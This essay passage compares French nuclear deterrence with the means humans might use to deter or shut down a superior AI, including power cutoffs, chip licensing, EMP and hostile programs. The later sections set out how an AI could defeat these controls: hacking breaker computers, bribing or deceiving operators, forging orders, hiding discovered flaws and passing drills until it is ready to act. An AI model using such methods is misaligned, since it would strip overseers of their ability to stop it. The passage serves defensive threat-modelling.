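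- A Soviet Union that had lost its main cities to France would then face an undamaged United States. General Guy Méry, the chief of the defense staff, argued in 1977 that neither superpower could tolerate being weakened in this way in front of the other.

Méry's argument extends the basic condition, since a weaker party can do more harm than its own weapons cause if its opponent has a strong rival waiting. De Gaulle went further in private and described the French force as a starter that would bring American weapons into a war. Pelopidas and Philippe think this was the role the force actually suited. If they are right, early French deterrence depended partly on the United States, and its record is weaker evidence that a small power can deter a large one alone.

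### The single nuclear warning

A threat to destroy cities is hard to believe unless France's survival is at stake. If Soviet tanks advanced through West Germany, there might never be one clear moment for a president to carry it out. In the 1960s Poirier proposed using small nuclear weapons to test the enemy's intentions and, if necessary, as a warning shot. Others wanted to use them to fight the Soviet army. Official statements wavered between these purposes until the mid-1970s, then settled on warning. In 1977 Prime Minister Raymond Barre described the weapons as first of all a deterrent and, if deterrence failed, a last and solemn warning before the apocalypse. François Mitterrand, who became president in 1981, abandoned the idea of using them on the battlefield.

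The current version of the policy appears in the French Ministry of Armed Forces' *La dissuasion nucléaire française* (2026). If a state attacked France after misjudging what France considers vital, France could carry out one nuclear strike to show that the conflict had changed in nature and to persuade the attacker to stop. France would not be obliged to carry out this strike and would not repeat it.

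France limited itself to one warning because it was the weaker side. A second warning would suggest that France was willing to trade limited strikes, and the side with more weapons can keep trading for longer. Poirier similarly argued that a small power's threat of retaliation deters only if the losses would come in a single blow instead of being spread over time. The warning gives a president an option between surrender and a suicidal full-scale strike. But it would still be a nuclear attack on a much stronger nuclear power, which might retaliate before considering what the warning meant.

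### How many warheads are enough

Under a principle called strict sufficiency, France aims to have enough warheads to do damage that any aggressor would find unacceptable, without trying to match other countries' arsenals. According to Chevreuil (2026), in CSIS's *Macron’s Île-Longue Speech*, the stockpile stood at over 540 warheads when Mitterrand began to reduce it in the early 1990s, President Nicolas Sarkozy set a ceiling of 300 in 2008, and the recent figure was about 290.

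On 2 March 2026, President Emmanuel Macron announced that he had ordered the first increase in France's nuclear arsenal since 1992, and that France would stop publishing the arsenal's size. In *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur la dissuasion* (Macron, 2026), he cited competitors' improving defenses, the rise of regional powers, possible coordination between adversaries, and the risks of proliferation. He had already pointed to Russian and Chinese work on protecting their territory, and to the planned American missile shield, Golden Dome. He denied that France was joining an arms race. Defense Minister Catherine Vautrin, in the French Ministry of Armed Forces' *Time for Strategic Clarity*, likewise said that France does not base the size of its arsenal on other countries' nuclear or conventional forces.

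Even if that is true, the number of warheads France needs still depends on the defenses its opponents build. Suppose it wants 20 warheads to reach their targets. If defenses stop half of those it launches, it must launch 40. If they stop 80%, it needs 100, and if they stop 95%, it needs 400, which is more than the old ceiling allowed. The damage France wants to do and the number of warheads its opponents have are the same in all three cases.

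In the 1970s France hardened its warheads against Soviet defenses and developed missiles that each carried several warheads. Planners judged that one submarine's load of 96 warheads would be enough to wear down those defenses. The ministry now maintains in its brochure that the sword will always beat the shield. If that is true, it is because states keep paying for better weapons. A country with a minimal deterrent can ignore an opponent's growing arsenal as long as the extra weapons do not threaten its own forces, but it has to keep up with every improvement in the opponent's ability to find, destroy or intercept those forces.

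The 2026 increase is an imperfect test of this because France had other motives. Chevreuil thinks that 290 warheads might still have been enough to deter, and that France also wanted to reassure European allies who are used to American thinking about protection. Fried notes that Macron did not use the term "strict sufficiency" and thinks the principle may be quietly eroding.

### What the French model relied on

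Because the Soviet Union could not move Moscow or its other cities, even a slow French program could target them for decades. Their residents had few ways to escape. When French officials began to worry in the late 1970s that Soviet civil defense and missile defense might protect the population, they talked more about destroying industry, which was harder to shelter.

The Soviet Union also had only a limited amount to gain from attacking France. Soviet leaders could leave France alone and still have their country, their alliance and their superpower status. The same French force would have been a much weaker deterrent to an attacker that expected to gain the whole world, or that thought it could not survive while France existed.

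Winning the war would not undo the harm from a French nuclear strike. An attacker could use what it won to cover a financial loss, but not to bring back its dead. Macron promised in 2026 that no state, however vast, would recover from such a strike. A superior AI that kept copies of itself in many places and could rebuild whatever it lost might have no target like Moscow, whose destruction would do it lasting harm.

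## What humans could threaten a superior AI with

Nobody has yet found a threat that would deter a superior AI as the threat to Moscow deterred the Soviet Union, but there are several candidates. People could stop supplying what an AI needs, such as labor, electricity and chips. They could also attack the systems it runs on by disconnecting networks, setting off an electromagnetic pulse or releasing hostile AI tools.

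### Withholding labor, electricity and chips

AI systems still depend on people for most physical work. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra writes in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence that if everyone died, AIs would need robots to maintain their power supply and the buildings that house their chips. To grow, they would also have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new power stations. Cotra calls AIs "self-sufficient" if they could keep this up indefinitely. AIs that killed everyone before reaching that point would also destroy themselves.

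This dependence protects people better against extinction than against subjugation. Cotra thinks AIs could plausibly take and keep control of the world while people still did key physical tasks for them, perhaps under coercion.

Withholding some things would hurt an AI much sooner than withholding others. A datacenter stops soon after it loses electricity, once any backup power runs out. A strike by repair crews would do harm more gradually, as machines broke down. Refusing to sell new chips would do even less at first, because the old ones would go on working. Slower harm gives an AI time to find another supplier or to force people back to work.

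Even cutting the power is harder than it sounds. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) notes that a powerful AI system runs on many computers in different places, so cutting the power at one site would not shut it down. The article also describes a 2024 proposal by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, for chips that would run only with valid authorization, so that people could withdraw computing power they had already sold. But countries would have to agree to put the mechanism in every advanced chip, and the mechanism would have to withstand attempts to get around it.

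In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, disagree about how long people will have this kind of leverage. Cotra thinks AIs will more likely than not be self-sufficient within ten years. Lee thinks there is less than a 10% chance of that within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years.

Much of their disagreement is about robots. Lee doubts that today's humanoid robots are close to matching human hands or can work for long without expensive repairs. He also points to knowledge that nobody has written down. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with all the machines and textbooks. Cotra expects companies to train AIs on these tasks because automating them would be profitable, and she expects later AIs to be better at working things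 out by trial and error. She also thinks a very capable AI might bypass ordinary robots by inventing tiny machines that copy themselves.

They also disagree about how many people an AI would need before it became self-sufficient. Cotra suggests that a largely automated AI civilization might need only thousands, wearing cameras and earpieces so that the AI could direct them. Lee thinks tens of millions is more realistic, because mines, forests and telephone lines all need workers on site. The number matters for deterrence because an AI that needed only a few thousand unskilled workers could pay them well or hold them captive, and a strike by everyone else would not harm it. Most of humanity could therefore lose its leverage years before AI became self-sufficient.

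### Attacking the systems an AI runs on

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the research organization RAND, considers an extreme case in which an AI has spread around the world and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat. Vermeer examines three measures the United States might be able to take alone and at short notice, and finds none of them reliable.

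Shutting down the internet could make it harder for the AI to spread and to coordinate its copies. But the internet has so many alternative routes that a complete shutdown is unlikely, and even then the AI would still be running on the machines it already occupied. People would also lose a network that many essential services depend on.

Nuclear explosions high above the Earth would produce an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can damage electronics and power grids. Nobody can be sure how much it would hurt an AI, since buildings and modern equipment offer varying protection. The pulse could also do enormous damage to civilian infrastructure, and other nuclear powers might think they were under attack and retaliate.

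Hostile AI tools would do less damage to everything else. Some would spread from machine to machine and compete with the rogue AI for computing power, while others would find and delete it. Vermeer thinks such tools are more likely to work, but they remain speculative. They might fail against a sophisticated opponent or escape human control.

Vermeer asked how to defeat an AI that had already gone rogue. He deliberately left out deterrence and coercion, as well as local measures such as cutting power to a datacenter. But a weapon too unreliable to win with can still deter, so an AI might hold back even if it thought a pulse would probably fail.

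The threat of an electromagnetic pulse would deter an AI only if the pulse could do it great harm. An AI with backups and protected robots might recover sooner than people, who would then have made their own position worse. An internet shutdown might do little more than delay a patient AI. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* argues more broadly that even physical force may lose its effect once an AI can copy itself and secure its own computing power or energy.

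### How much leverage is enough

Mohseni's model puts withholding and attack into one condition. People and an AI have to divide a fixed stock of resources, and the AI cares only about its own goal. The condition uses three quantities:

- *θ* (theta) is the AI's independence, the fraction of its full output that it could produce without human cooperation. At 0 it depends on people completely, and at 1 it does not need them at all.
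- *γ* (gamma) is the output people could cost the AI if the two sides failed to agree, as a fraction of its full output.
- *x_h* is the share of resources people need to be as well off as they were before AI.

The AI will accept an arrangement that leaves people that well off only if

*x_h* < 1 − *θ* + *γ*

Suppose the AI would produce 100 if it had all the resources and full human cooperation, and 90 without cooperation (*θ* = 0.9). If people can also destroy 15 (*γ* = 0.15), the AI ends up with 75 without a deal. It therefore accepts any deal that leaves it more than 75, so it will give people up to a quarter of the resources. If they need a fifth (*x_h* = 0.2), a deal is possible.

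| Case | *γ* | AI's full output | AI's output without a deal | Most it would leave people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People can destroy 5 | 0.05 | 100 | 85 | 15% |
| People can destroy 15 | 0.15 | 100 | 75 | 25% |
| People can destroy 15, but the AI's output has grown tenfold | 0.015 | 1,000 | 885 | 11.5% |
| The same, and the AI no longer needs people | 0.015 | 1,000 | 985 | 1.5% |

People get the 20% they need only in the second case. In the third, they can do as much damage as before, but the loss is now minor for the AI. Mohseni assumes, but does not prove, that growing capability makes an AI more independent and reduces the relative harm people can do to it.

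Meeting the condition does not guarantee a good deal. People also need enough resources to keep their labor and institutions going, and if that takes more than the AI is willing to give, there may be no deal that restores their old standard of living. Even if there is one, an AI that bargains hard can hold out for a deal that is worse for people. Mohseni tested 16,384 combinations of assumptions in which people could withhold cooperation but could not damage the AI. A deal that benefited both sides was possible in 62% of them, but bargaining produced one in only 37%. These figures depend on the ranges Mohseni chose and are not probabilities.

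One objection is that growth could let people live on a smaller share of resources. In the version of the model Mohseni uses for calculations, *x_h* is inversely proportional to how productively people can use resources. If people could use them ten times as productively while the AI's output also grew tenfold, people would need only 2%. The 11.5% in the third case would then be more than enough, but the 1.5% in the fourth would still fall short. Mohseni replies that people need land, food and energy, which technology can reduce only up to a point, whereas an AI with an open-ended goal can use any resources it gets.

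The table also suggests that a lasting equalizer would have to destroy a fixed fraction of whatever the AI had, so that the damage grew with the AI. A hostile program that could spread through all of an AI's machines would, in principle, do more damage the more machines there were. That is a reason to take such programs seriously, though nobody knows whether they would work against an AI better at writing software than the people who released them.

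### What a selfish AI might leave alone

The economist Henry Thompson is more hopeful in the June 2026 version of *Some economics of artificial superintelligence*. He imagines a superintelligent AI that doesn't care about people but wants their zinc, which it can either buy or steal. He then removes people's protections in this scenario one at a time.

At first, people can punish theft. The AI would rather steal the zinc than pay for it, but it would rather pay than be punished. So it buys the zinc as long as punishing a theft would harm people less than tolerating it. Very destructive sanctions therefore don't deter small thefts, because people wouldn't destroy a power grid in response to the theft of a truckload of zinc.

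Next, the AI becomes too strong to punish, but people can move some of their production to a rival AI's territory. If the first AI steals everything, they leave, and it has less to take in future. So it may prefer to take a moderate amount so that they stay.

People then lose the option of leaving. Thompson borrows the economist Mancur Olson's argument that a ruler with a secure monopoly has a stake in its subjects' prosperity. If the AI takes everything, people have little reason to produce more, so the AI may gain more by taxing them.

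The patience condition is the same with or without rivals. Let *S* be what the AI gains by taking everything once, *s* what it can still take in each later period, and *T* what it gets in every period if it limits itself. Let *δ* be the value today of one unit received next period, so that a more patient AI has a *δ* closer to 1. The AI limits itself if

*δ*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

Suppose taking everything yields 100 now and 10 in every later period, while taxing yields 40 in every period. The AI taxes if its discount factor *δ* is at least two-thirds. At 0.9, taxing is worth 400 and taking everything is worth 190. At 0.5, taxing is worth 80 and taking everything is worth 110. Thompson expects a digital AI to be patient because it can keep backups and has no natural lifespan. He also warns against a proposal to make AIs safer by giving them only short-term goals, since a powerful AI with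 no interest in the future would have no reason to hold back.

In the last case, the AI gets only one chance to take anything, so it has no long-term stake in people. Thompson replies that it cannot steal what people have not yet made, so they produce only enough to live on and offer to make more if the AI pays in advance. If the promised zinc is worth 50 to the AI on delivery and ignoring people is worth 30, the AI will pay as long as it values a unit delivered later at least 0.6 times as much as a unit today.

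| What people still have | What a patient AI does | What an impatient AI does |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions they are willing to use | Buys the zinc | Buys the zinc |
| Rival AIs to flee to | Takes a moderate amount each period | Takes everything once, after which people flee to a rival that takes less |
| Nowhere to flee | Takes a moderate amount each period | Takes everything it can, every period |
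| Only their future output, with an AI that has one chance to take it | Pays in advance | Ignores people, who live at subsistence level |

Thompson describes human welfare as getting worse at each step, but his payoffs only partly support this. People do lose when sanctions stop working, because the AI no longer pays for what it takes. Losing the ability to flee is disastrous if the AI is impatient, but makes no further difference if it is patient. In the last step, a patient AI pays people again, and even an impatient one leaves them alone.

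That last result depends on people being free to stop working. Thompson accepts that an AI might enslave them instead, but argues that a patient owner would still provide its workers with food, education and medical care if that made them more productive. This may be a reason to expect people to survive, but it hardly gives them a way to deter the AI.

### Whether human work stays valuable

Thompson's argument depends on human output remaining worth having. He relies on comparative advantage, the principle that it can be beneficial to leave a task to someone who is worse at it. An AI might mine zinc better than people do and still leave the mining to them, because it has more valuable uses for its computing power.

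Mohseni accepts that comparative advantage can give human work some value to an AI. But people also use land and energy that the AI could use itself, so it gains from keeping them only if their work is worth more to it than those resources. If people add 10% to the AI's output but need 20% of the resources, a selfish AI does better without them. Horses could still pull plows after the tractor arrived, but most of the horse and mule population in the United States disappeared.

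The same problem appears in Thompson's patience condition if the AI can replace people. Suppose it seizes their land and sends in robots, which produce 50 in every later period instead of 10. Taxing still yields 40. Stealing is now better in every period, so no amount of patience protects people. The more patient the AI is, the more it gains from replacing them.

So the two models are consistent. In Mohseni's model, an AI that leaves people a share *x* keeps 1 − *x* of its full output, while one that takes everything gets *θ*. The AI does better by leaving them a share only if *x* is less than 1 − *θ*, which is Mohseni's condition without the threat of damage. Thompson in effect assumes that *θ* stays low enough for this to hold. Competition between AIs cannot raise this limit. If *θ* is 0.9, Mohseni finds that rival AIs would offer people at most 10% of the resources for their cooperation,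 and copies of one model might not bid against each other at all.

Thompson also sets a lower standard than Mohseni. Thompson asks whether people can avoid having everything taken from them, whereas Mohseni asks whether they can be as well off as before AI. If an AI taxed people but left them a tenth of the world's resources, the outcome might meet Thompson's standard but not Mohseni's.

Thompson thinks an AI that needed nothing from people would have little reason to steal from them, though it might still harm them as a side effect, for instance through pollution. He suggests that people could pay it to stop. But an AI that needs nothing from people may not want anything they could offer. Mohseni agrees that such an AI could leave people unharmed if it could get all it wanted without touching what they have. An AI with an open-ended goal, however, would eventually want their land and energy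 too. People's only leverage would then be their ability to damage it, so Mohseni recommends preserving that ability.

### Who would hold the leverage

Even a vital resource gives its suppliers no leverage if the AI can make them compete to sell it. Suppose an AI would lose 30 units of value without electricity, and any of three identical power companies could supply all it needs. If one demands 25 units, another can offer the same supply for 20. The bidding continues until the seller gets no more than it would have had without a deal. Mohseni proves that competition removes the suppliers' leverage however much the AI depends on the resource. They can keep leverage only by acting together or by controlling a chokepoint, which is something the AI cannot get elsewhere.

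Whoever controls a chokepoint may use it only for their own benefit. In Mohseni's example, 5% of the population controlled what the AI needed, such as computing. This group stayed better off than before AI until *θ* passed 0.92, even if the AI cared nothing for people. For everyone else to do as well, the AI had to give human welfare a weight (*α*) of 0.81 when *θ* was only 0.5, and 0.96 when *θ* was 0.9. The gap arose because Mohseni assumed that the others had less bargaining power and would lose more in a conflict.

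Plans to control AI by licensing chips face a serious problem. A country that sold unlicensed chips could undercut the others, and a small group that held all the licenses could bargain for its own safety alone.

Nobody can undercut a threat to do damage in the same way. If ten countries could each cripple an AI's datacenters, a deal with nine of them would still leave it exposed to the tenth. But the AI could offer each country a separate peace, and a safe country might not risk a war to protect the others. De Gaulle similarly doubted that the Americans would fight for France.

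## Keeping a deterrent from being destroyed first

Ten countries that could each cripple an AI's datacenters would deter it only if it could not disable their weapons first. Nuclear states have the same worry about one another. To keep a second-strike capability, they harden their weapons (such as by putting missiles in concrete silos), hide them, keep them moving, and build enough of them that some should survive.

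According to Press (2023), in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, the physical properties of nuclear weapons suit them to surviving a first strike and retaliating. They are small, so they are hard to find. Each does so much damage that an attacker must destroy nearly all of them. Missile defenses also let some missiles through, so a weapon that survives will probably reach its target.

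Weapons that survive an attack are useless without crews, orders and a route to the target. Long and Green (2015), in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, quote the strategist Albert Wohlstetter, who listed six such requirements and warned that a force had to meet all of them.

### What accuracy and sensors have changed

The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue that new technology is making it harder to protect nuclear weapons by hardening or hiding them. A silo can survive a near miss but not a direct hit, so its survival depends on how close a warhead lands. In 1985, half the warheads from an American Minuteman III missile would have landed within 183 meters of the target. For the upgraded missile, that distance is about 120 meters. Press calculates that two of these warheads had a 79% chance of destroying a Russian silo in 1985 and would have about a 96% chance now.

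Submarine missiles improved even more. In International Security's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017), Lieber and Press estimate that one submarine warhead had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90% chance in 2017. If warheads succeed or fail independently, two of the 2017 warheads would have a 99% chance of destroying a silo and three would have a 99.9% chance, compared with about 25% for three of the 1985 warheads.

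Attackers once had to stop at two warheads per silo, because the explosion of one could destroy or deflect the next. Lieber and Press think greater accuracy removed this limit, as Ludvik (2017) explains in *Article Review 88*. If no warhead misses, a silo survives only when the warhead sent against it fails on the way, and then there is no explosion at the silo to stop another warhead from destroying it.

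Accuracy also allows smaller bombs. A bomb's destructive radius grows with the cube root of its power, so halving the miss distance lets an attacker use a bomb one-eighth as powerful. Press expects attackers to be increasingly able to use conventional weapons, and expects that lower civilian casualties might make them less reluctant to strike.

The threat to hidden and mobile weapons comes from sensors. Radar satellites can see through cloud, drones can watch one place for long periods, and ground sensors can detect the vibration of a passing launcher. Computers can then search the data for patterns that human analysts would miss. But Lieber and Press have no figures for the threat from sensors comparable to those for silos. Ludvik points out that their evidence on submarines dates from the Cold War, and that their analysis of North Korea's roads does not apply directly to countries as large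 as Russia and China.

Rachel Carr and Thomas MacDonald of MIT made a similar objection in 2018. They accepted the point about silos but thought the argument about sensors covered only the seekers' gains. Lieber and Press replied that countermeasures do work, but that rich, technically advanced countries will find them easier to afford. That puts weaker parties at a disadvantage.

Lieber and Press had begun this work with a model of an American first strike on Russia, published in 2006. They used the same kind of model that Cold War analysts had used to demonstrate stalemate (Lieber and Press, 2016, *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict*). The result suggested that the United States could by then destroy the whole Russian arsenal.

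### How many weapons have to survive

Even a very effective attack may leave some weapons intact. Suppose an attacker has the same chance, *d*, of destroying each of 100 weapons, and the outcomes are independent. The chance that none survives is then *d*¹⁰⁰.

| Chance of destroying each weapon | Average survivors out of 100 | Chance that none of 100 survives | Chance that none of 20 survives |
|---|---|---|---|
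| 95% | 5 | 0.6% | 36% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% | 98% |

An attacker with a 95% chance of destroying each of a defender's 100 weapons will almost certainly face retaliation. If the defender has only 20 weapons, the same attacker has better than a one-in-three chance of destroying them all. This is why Lieber and Press worry about arms reductions that leave the attacker's conventional weapons and sensors untouched.

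The attacker in the basic example held back if the chance of retaliation was above 9%. Even if a first strike had a 99.9% chance of destroying each of 100 weapons, there would be about a 9.5% chance that at least one survived. That would be just enough to deter the attacker, provided that one weapon could do all the threatened harm and the defender was certain to use it. If the defender had only a 50% chance of using it, the threat would fail.

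Strategists disagree about whether such small chances are enough to deter. Press counts Waltz among the optimists, who think so. Pessimists reply that deterrence also has to work on an enraged or desperate enemy in the middle of a war. Press notes that nearly all nuclear states have sided with the pessimists when building their forces. China was the exception for years, but it too has begun to build a force that could reliably retaliate.

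Missile defense can help an attacker escape retaliation. If a first strike has a 99% chance of destroying each weapon and the attacker's defenses stop 90% of the survivors, each weapon has only a one-in-1,000 chance of getting through. Against an arsenal of about 100 weapons, the attacker then has a 90% chance of escaping retaliation altogether, the same as if its first strike had been 99.9% effective without missile defense.

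### A flaw that all the weapons share

These sums assume that destroying one weapon does not make it easier to destroy the next. If every weapon relies on the same software or communications, an attacker may need to find only one flaw.

Suppose an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each of 100 weapons, independently of the others. The chance that none survives is 0.6%. If there is also a 5% chance that the attacker knows of a flaw that disables all of them, the chance that none survives rises to about 5.6%. Building another 900 weapons would barely help, because the 5% chance of total failure would remain. A second force that did the same job with entirely different equipment would help much more. If each force had its own 5% chance of a fatal flaw, and the flaws were unrelated, the chance of losing both that way would be 0.25%.

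Different kinds of weapons can still share a weakness. The Soviet Union had land-based missiles, submarines and bombers, but Long and Green cite a report that American eavesdroppers found a weakness that would have let the United States block the high command's orders to all three. The Soviet Union apparently fixed it later.

Accidents can also expose such links. In October 2010, a fault disrupted communications between 50 American missiles in Wyoming and their five launch control centers. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the evidence pointed to a failed mechanical part. Routine status checks fell out of sync and jammed the system, and crews needed about 45 minutes to isolate the problem. The missiles were a ninth of the country's land-based force, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Pentagon: Equipment outage at Wyoming nuke site*. The Air Force said it never lost the ability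 to launch them.

An attacker's weapons can also share flaws. Leitenberg (1985), in *United States Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities*, lists reasons to distrust calculations that a first strike would succeed. Missiles may be less reliable or less accurate than tests suggest, especially when a country launches hundreds at once, which nobody has done. The defender may also fire before the attacking warheads land. Leitenberg found that from the mid-1970s the United States lost much of its ability to disarm the Soviet Union, because the Soviet Union had hardened its silos and built many more warheads. The study shows that a defender can recover from a period of vulnerability if it has time.

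### Whether AI could find the hidden weapons

The argument that AI will expose hidden weapons is largely about cost. Pimpale (2026, *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*) argues that disarming a nuclear power has always been too expensive rather than physically impossible. An attacker would have to find submarines and mobile launchers, destroy silos, prevent a launch on warning and intercept any surviving missiles. Pimpale expects that by the mid-2030s AI could do most of the research and engineering and make military hardware about ten times cheaper. The leading country could then afford large fleets of radar satellites to detect mobile launchers and submarine wakes, and underwater drones to follow the submarines.

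The figures are less convincing than the general idea. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the cost of an interceptor falls from $10 million to $100,000. That is a hundredfold saving, whereas a tenfold saving would only bring the interceptor down to the price of the missile. In the accounts he uses from two rocket companies, research and administration are about half to two-thirds of spending. Even if AI did all of that work for free, total costs would only fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the saving would have to come from cheaper parts and manufacturing, which Pimpale does expect.

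Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, were more skeptical in an interview with 80,000 Hours, which produces a podcast about global risks. They thought AI would help an attacker try to destroy a rival's weapons, cut them off from their commanders or intercept them in flight. But the oceans are vast, radar hardly penetrates seawater, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide. A single submarine that escaped could carry as many as 200 warheads. Defenders also have cheap countermeasures, such as playing recordings of submarine noise underwater or hanging nets over roads to hide launchers from satellites.

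Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, examined quantum sensors, satellites, new acoustic methods and AI, and found that only AI analysis of passive sonar, which listens without sending out sound, would improve submarine detection. Sanchez expects this improvement to be gradual and thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, also expects submarines to remain reliable, for at least 20 years, partly because countries can install new sensors more easily in their own waters than in an enemy's. Sensors in home waters would protect a country's submarines by detecting whatever was hunting them.

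But confident experts have underestimated submarine tracking before. Long and Green show that the US Navy had considerable success secretly following Soviet submarines during the Cold War, when many civilian analysts thought nobody could do this to a whole fleet. Soviet submarines had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the Atlantic, and microphones on the seabed could detect them from hundreds of miles away. American submarines then followed some of them for entire patrols. The Soviet Union eventually recovered much of its security with longer-range missiles, which its submarines could fire from home waters.

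The evidence on mobile missiles is also disputed. In the 1991 Gulf War, American aircraft flew about 1,500 missions against Iraq's mobile Scud launchers without one confirmed kill. Long and Green think this is weak evidence that mobile nuclear missiles would survive. The United States had not studied the Scuds' hiding places beforehand, and with nuclear weapons it could have destroyed a much larger area around each suspected launcher.

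The skeptics are more convincing about known technologies and rivalry between states, but a superior AI weakens both parts of their case. It might invent ways of finding submarines that no study could have assessed, though Winter-Levy cites the RAND researcher Edward Geist's argument that some of these search problems may be too hard for even very advanced computers. Winter-Levy and Lalwani also argue that a president would hesitate to risk the country on an AI's claim to have found every Chinese weapon, and that governments take years to adopt new technology. An AI acting for itself, however, would not need a president's approval.

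### Which human threats an AI could disable first

Nuclear weapons are the best protected of the things people might use to harm an AI. The United States generally avoids making them depend on outside signals for guidance, and Lalwani says some command bunkers are about 700 meters underground. A datacenter's power cutoff is much easier to find because it is beside the machines it is supposed to stop. If a computer controls the circuit breakers, an AI that has broken into that computer can stop them from cutting the power.

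Having many chips that need authorization to run would give little protection if they all used the same mechanism, because an AI that found a way around it could run every chip without authorization. Programs written to attack an AI have a similar weakness. An attacker that finds one submarine must still find the others, but an AI that obtained one copy of a hostile program could learn which flaw it exploits and fix that flaw everywhere, making even well-hidden copies useless.

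A deterrent that only partly survives a first strike is also less useful against an AI. If 5 of 100 nuclear weapons survive, the defender can still destroy five cities, but if people can still cut the power at 5 of 100 equal datacenters, the AI loses only 5% of its computing. If people could originally reduce an AI's output by 15%, and it disabled 95% of their means of doing so in advance, they could then reduce its output by less than 1%. The number of surviving means is therefore a poor guide to how much deterrence remains, unless each can do harm on the scale of a nuclear weapon.

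An AI might also leave the equipment alone and capture the people who run it, by bribing, threatening or deceiving them. How easy this is depends on how many people must agree to use it. Suppose five people control a cutoff. Each has a 10% chance of having been captured when it is needed, and a 1% chance of trying to use it by mistake in an ordinary year. Suppose also that all these chances are independent.

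| Who must act | Chance that the cutoff works when needed | Chance of a mistaken shutdown in a year |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 59% | Almost none |
| Any three | 99.1% | 0.001% |
| Any one | 99.999% | 4.9% |

Letting any one of the five people act alone makes capture very difficult, but it also makes mistaken shutdowns more likely, which weakens assurance. Requiring any three of the five to agree avoids most of both problems. But this depends on the five acting independently, and an AI could undermine that by sending them all the same forged order or blocking the one network they use to talk to one another.

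### What hand-operated systems would buy

An AI cannot remotely hack a breaker that someone has to pull by hand, and a software flaw cannot disable all such breakers at once. To stop people from using them, the AI would need robots or human helpers at each site, or have to fool the people there. This makes a surprise attack harder and gives people more chances to notice it.

The Iraqi Scud crews show the drawbacks of limiting radio use. Long and Green report that the crews took orders by landline and courier, so there were few radio signals for the Americans to intercept. But relying on landlines and couriers tied the launchers to major roads and would have tied them to agreed meeting places. Sending orders this way would also be slow. An attacker can use the delay to search for the surviving weapons, and an AI could use it to copy itself elsewhere.

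Old-fashioned communications do not protect people from deception either. Long and Green report that American intelligence recorded the voices of Soviet ground controllers and could have used the recordings in a war to give Soviet pilots false instructions. An AI that could imitate anyone's voice could do this much more easily. People could require orders on paper, delivered by someone they knew, but every such precaution would slow the response further.

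A hand-operated system can also leave a digital trail. An AI might find a secret cutoff through purchase records, building plans or visitors' phones. Long and Green stress that tracking mobile missiles depends on watching their routines for a long time before a crisis. An AI that already handled a company's email and maintenance schedules would have plenty of opportunity to do the same.

Press recommends a mix of mobile and hardened weapons, which forces an attacker to solve several problems at once and may give the defender warning if one part of the attack takes longer. People facing an AI could similarly combine hand-operated breakers at datacenters with separate controls at power stations, run by different staff using different equipment. The two sets of controls would be independent only if the power company did not also rely on the AI.

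### How people would know it was failing

Winter-Levy points out that if a country filled the ocean with sensors or built a huge missile defense, its rivals could see it happening and would have time to respond. He worries more about better analysis of data that a country already collects, which could let it find every one of a rival's launchers without building anything new.

Press gives submarines as an example of a force that could change from the safest to the most vulnerable without any outward sign. The Soviets did get a few clues during the Cold War that their submarines could be tracked. American submarines collided with the Soviet submarines they were following at least three times in 1970, and a spy ring inside the US Navy later gave Moscow a better idea of what the Americans could do.

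The side that gains such an advantage often has good reason to hide it. Green and Long, in *Conceal or Reveal?*, find that states are more likely to reveal a secret capability when they could replace it and when the opponent might be unable to counter it. An AI that found a flaw in a shutdown system would usually have reason to hide it, because engineers could repair the flaw once they knew about it. If the AI hid the flaw, the people in charge would go on believing that the threat of shutdown deterred it when it no longer did.

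Regular drills would catch some failures. People could cut the power to a datacenter without warning and check whether everything stopped, or ask an outside team to try bribing the operators. Unexplained searches for wiring diagrams or unusual attempts to contact staff would be warning signs. But an AI could let every drill succeed and interfere only when it was ready to act, and it would learn more about the procedure from each drill.

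The attacker also has trouble testing its attack. Winter-Levy notes that a state cannot try out malware on a rival's nuclear command network, because the test might look like the start of a war, and a simulation is only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of the real network. That uncertainty would protect people less at a datacenter with ordinary commercial breakers and control software, because an AI could practice on identical equipment until its attack worked.

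## Retaliation that works without living decision-makers

Even a well-hidden missile is useless if nobody is left to order its launch. A decapitation attack, which targets a country's leaders and command posts, may need only a few weapons, while disarming the country could take hundreds. France made its threat easier to believe by letting one person decide whether to launch, but this also meant an attacker could try to prevent retaliation by killing that person.

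If an attacker has an 80% chance of killing or cutting off everyone who can give the order, the chance of retaliation cannot be higher than 20%, however many weapons survive. Soviet officials took this danger seriously. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) reports interviews in which the Communist Party official Vitalii Kataev said that American Pershing II missiles in Europe could not reach most Soviet missiles, so their only possible target was the leadership in Moscow. A superior AI might not have to kill anyone, because it could isolate leaders by blocking their messages or forging replies.

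### Giving the order in advance

A leader can authorize subordinates to retaliate if they lose contact. This makes it harder to prevent retaliation by killing the leader, but it gives more people the power to start a war by mistake. Similarly, letting any one of five people shut down a datacenter makes mistaken shutdowns more likely.

In Britain, a small country with a concentrated population, each new prime minister writes four identical letters by hand, one for each missile submarine, saying what the commander should do if a nuclear attack has destroyed the government. The basic options are to retaliate, not to retaliate, to join an ally's forces, or to use the commander's own judgment. When a prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unopened.

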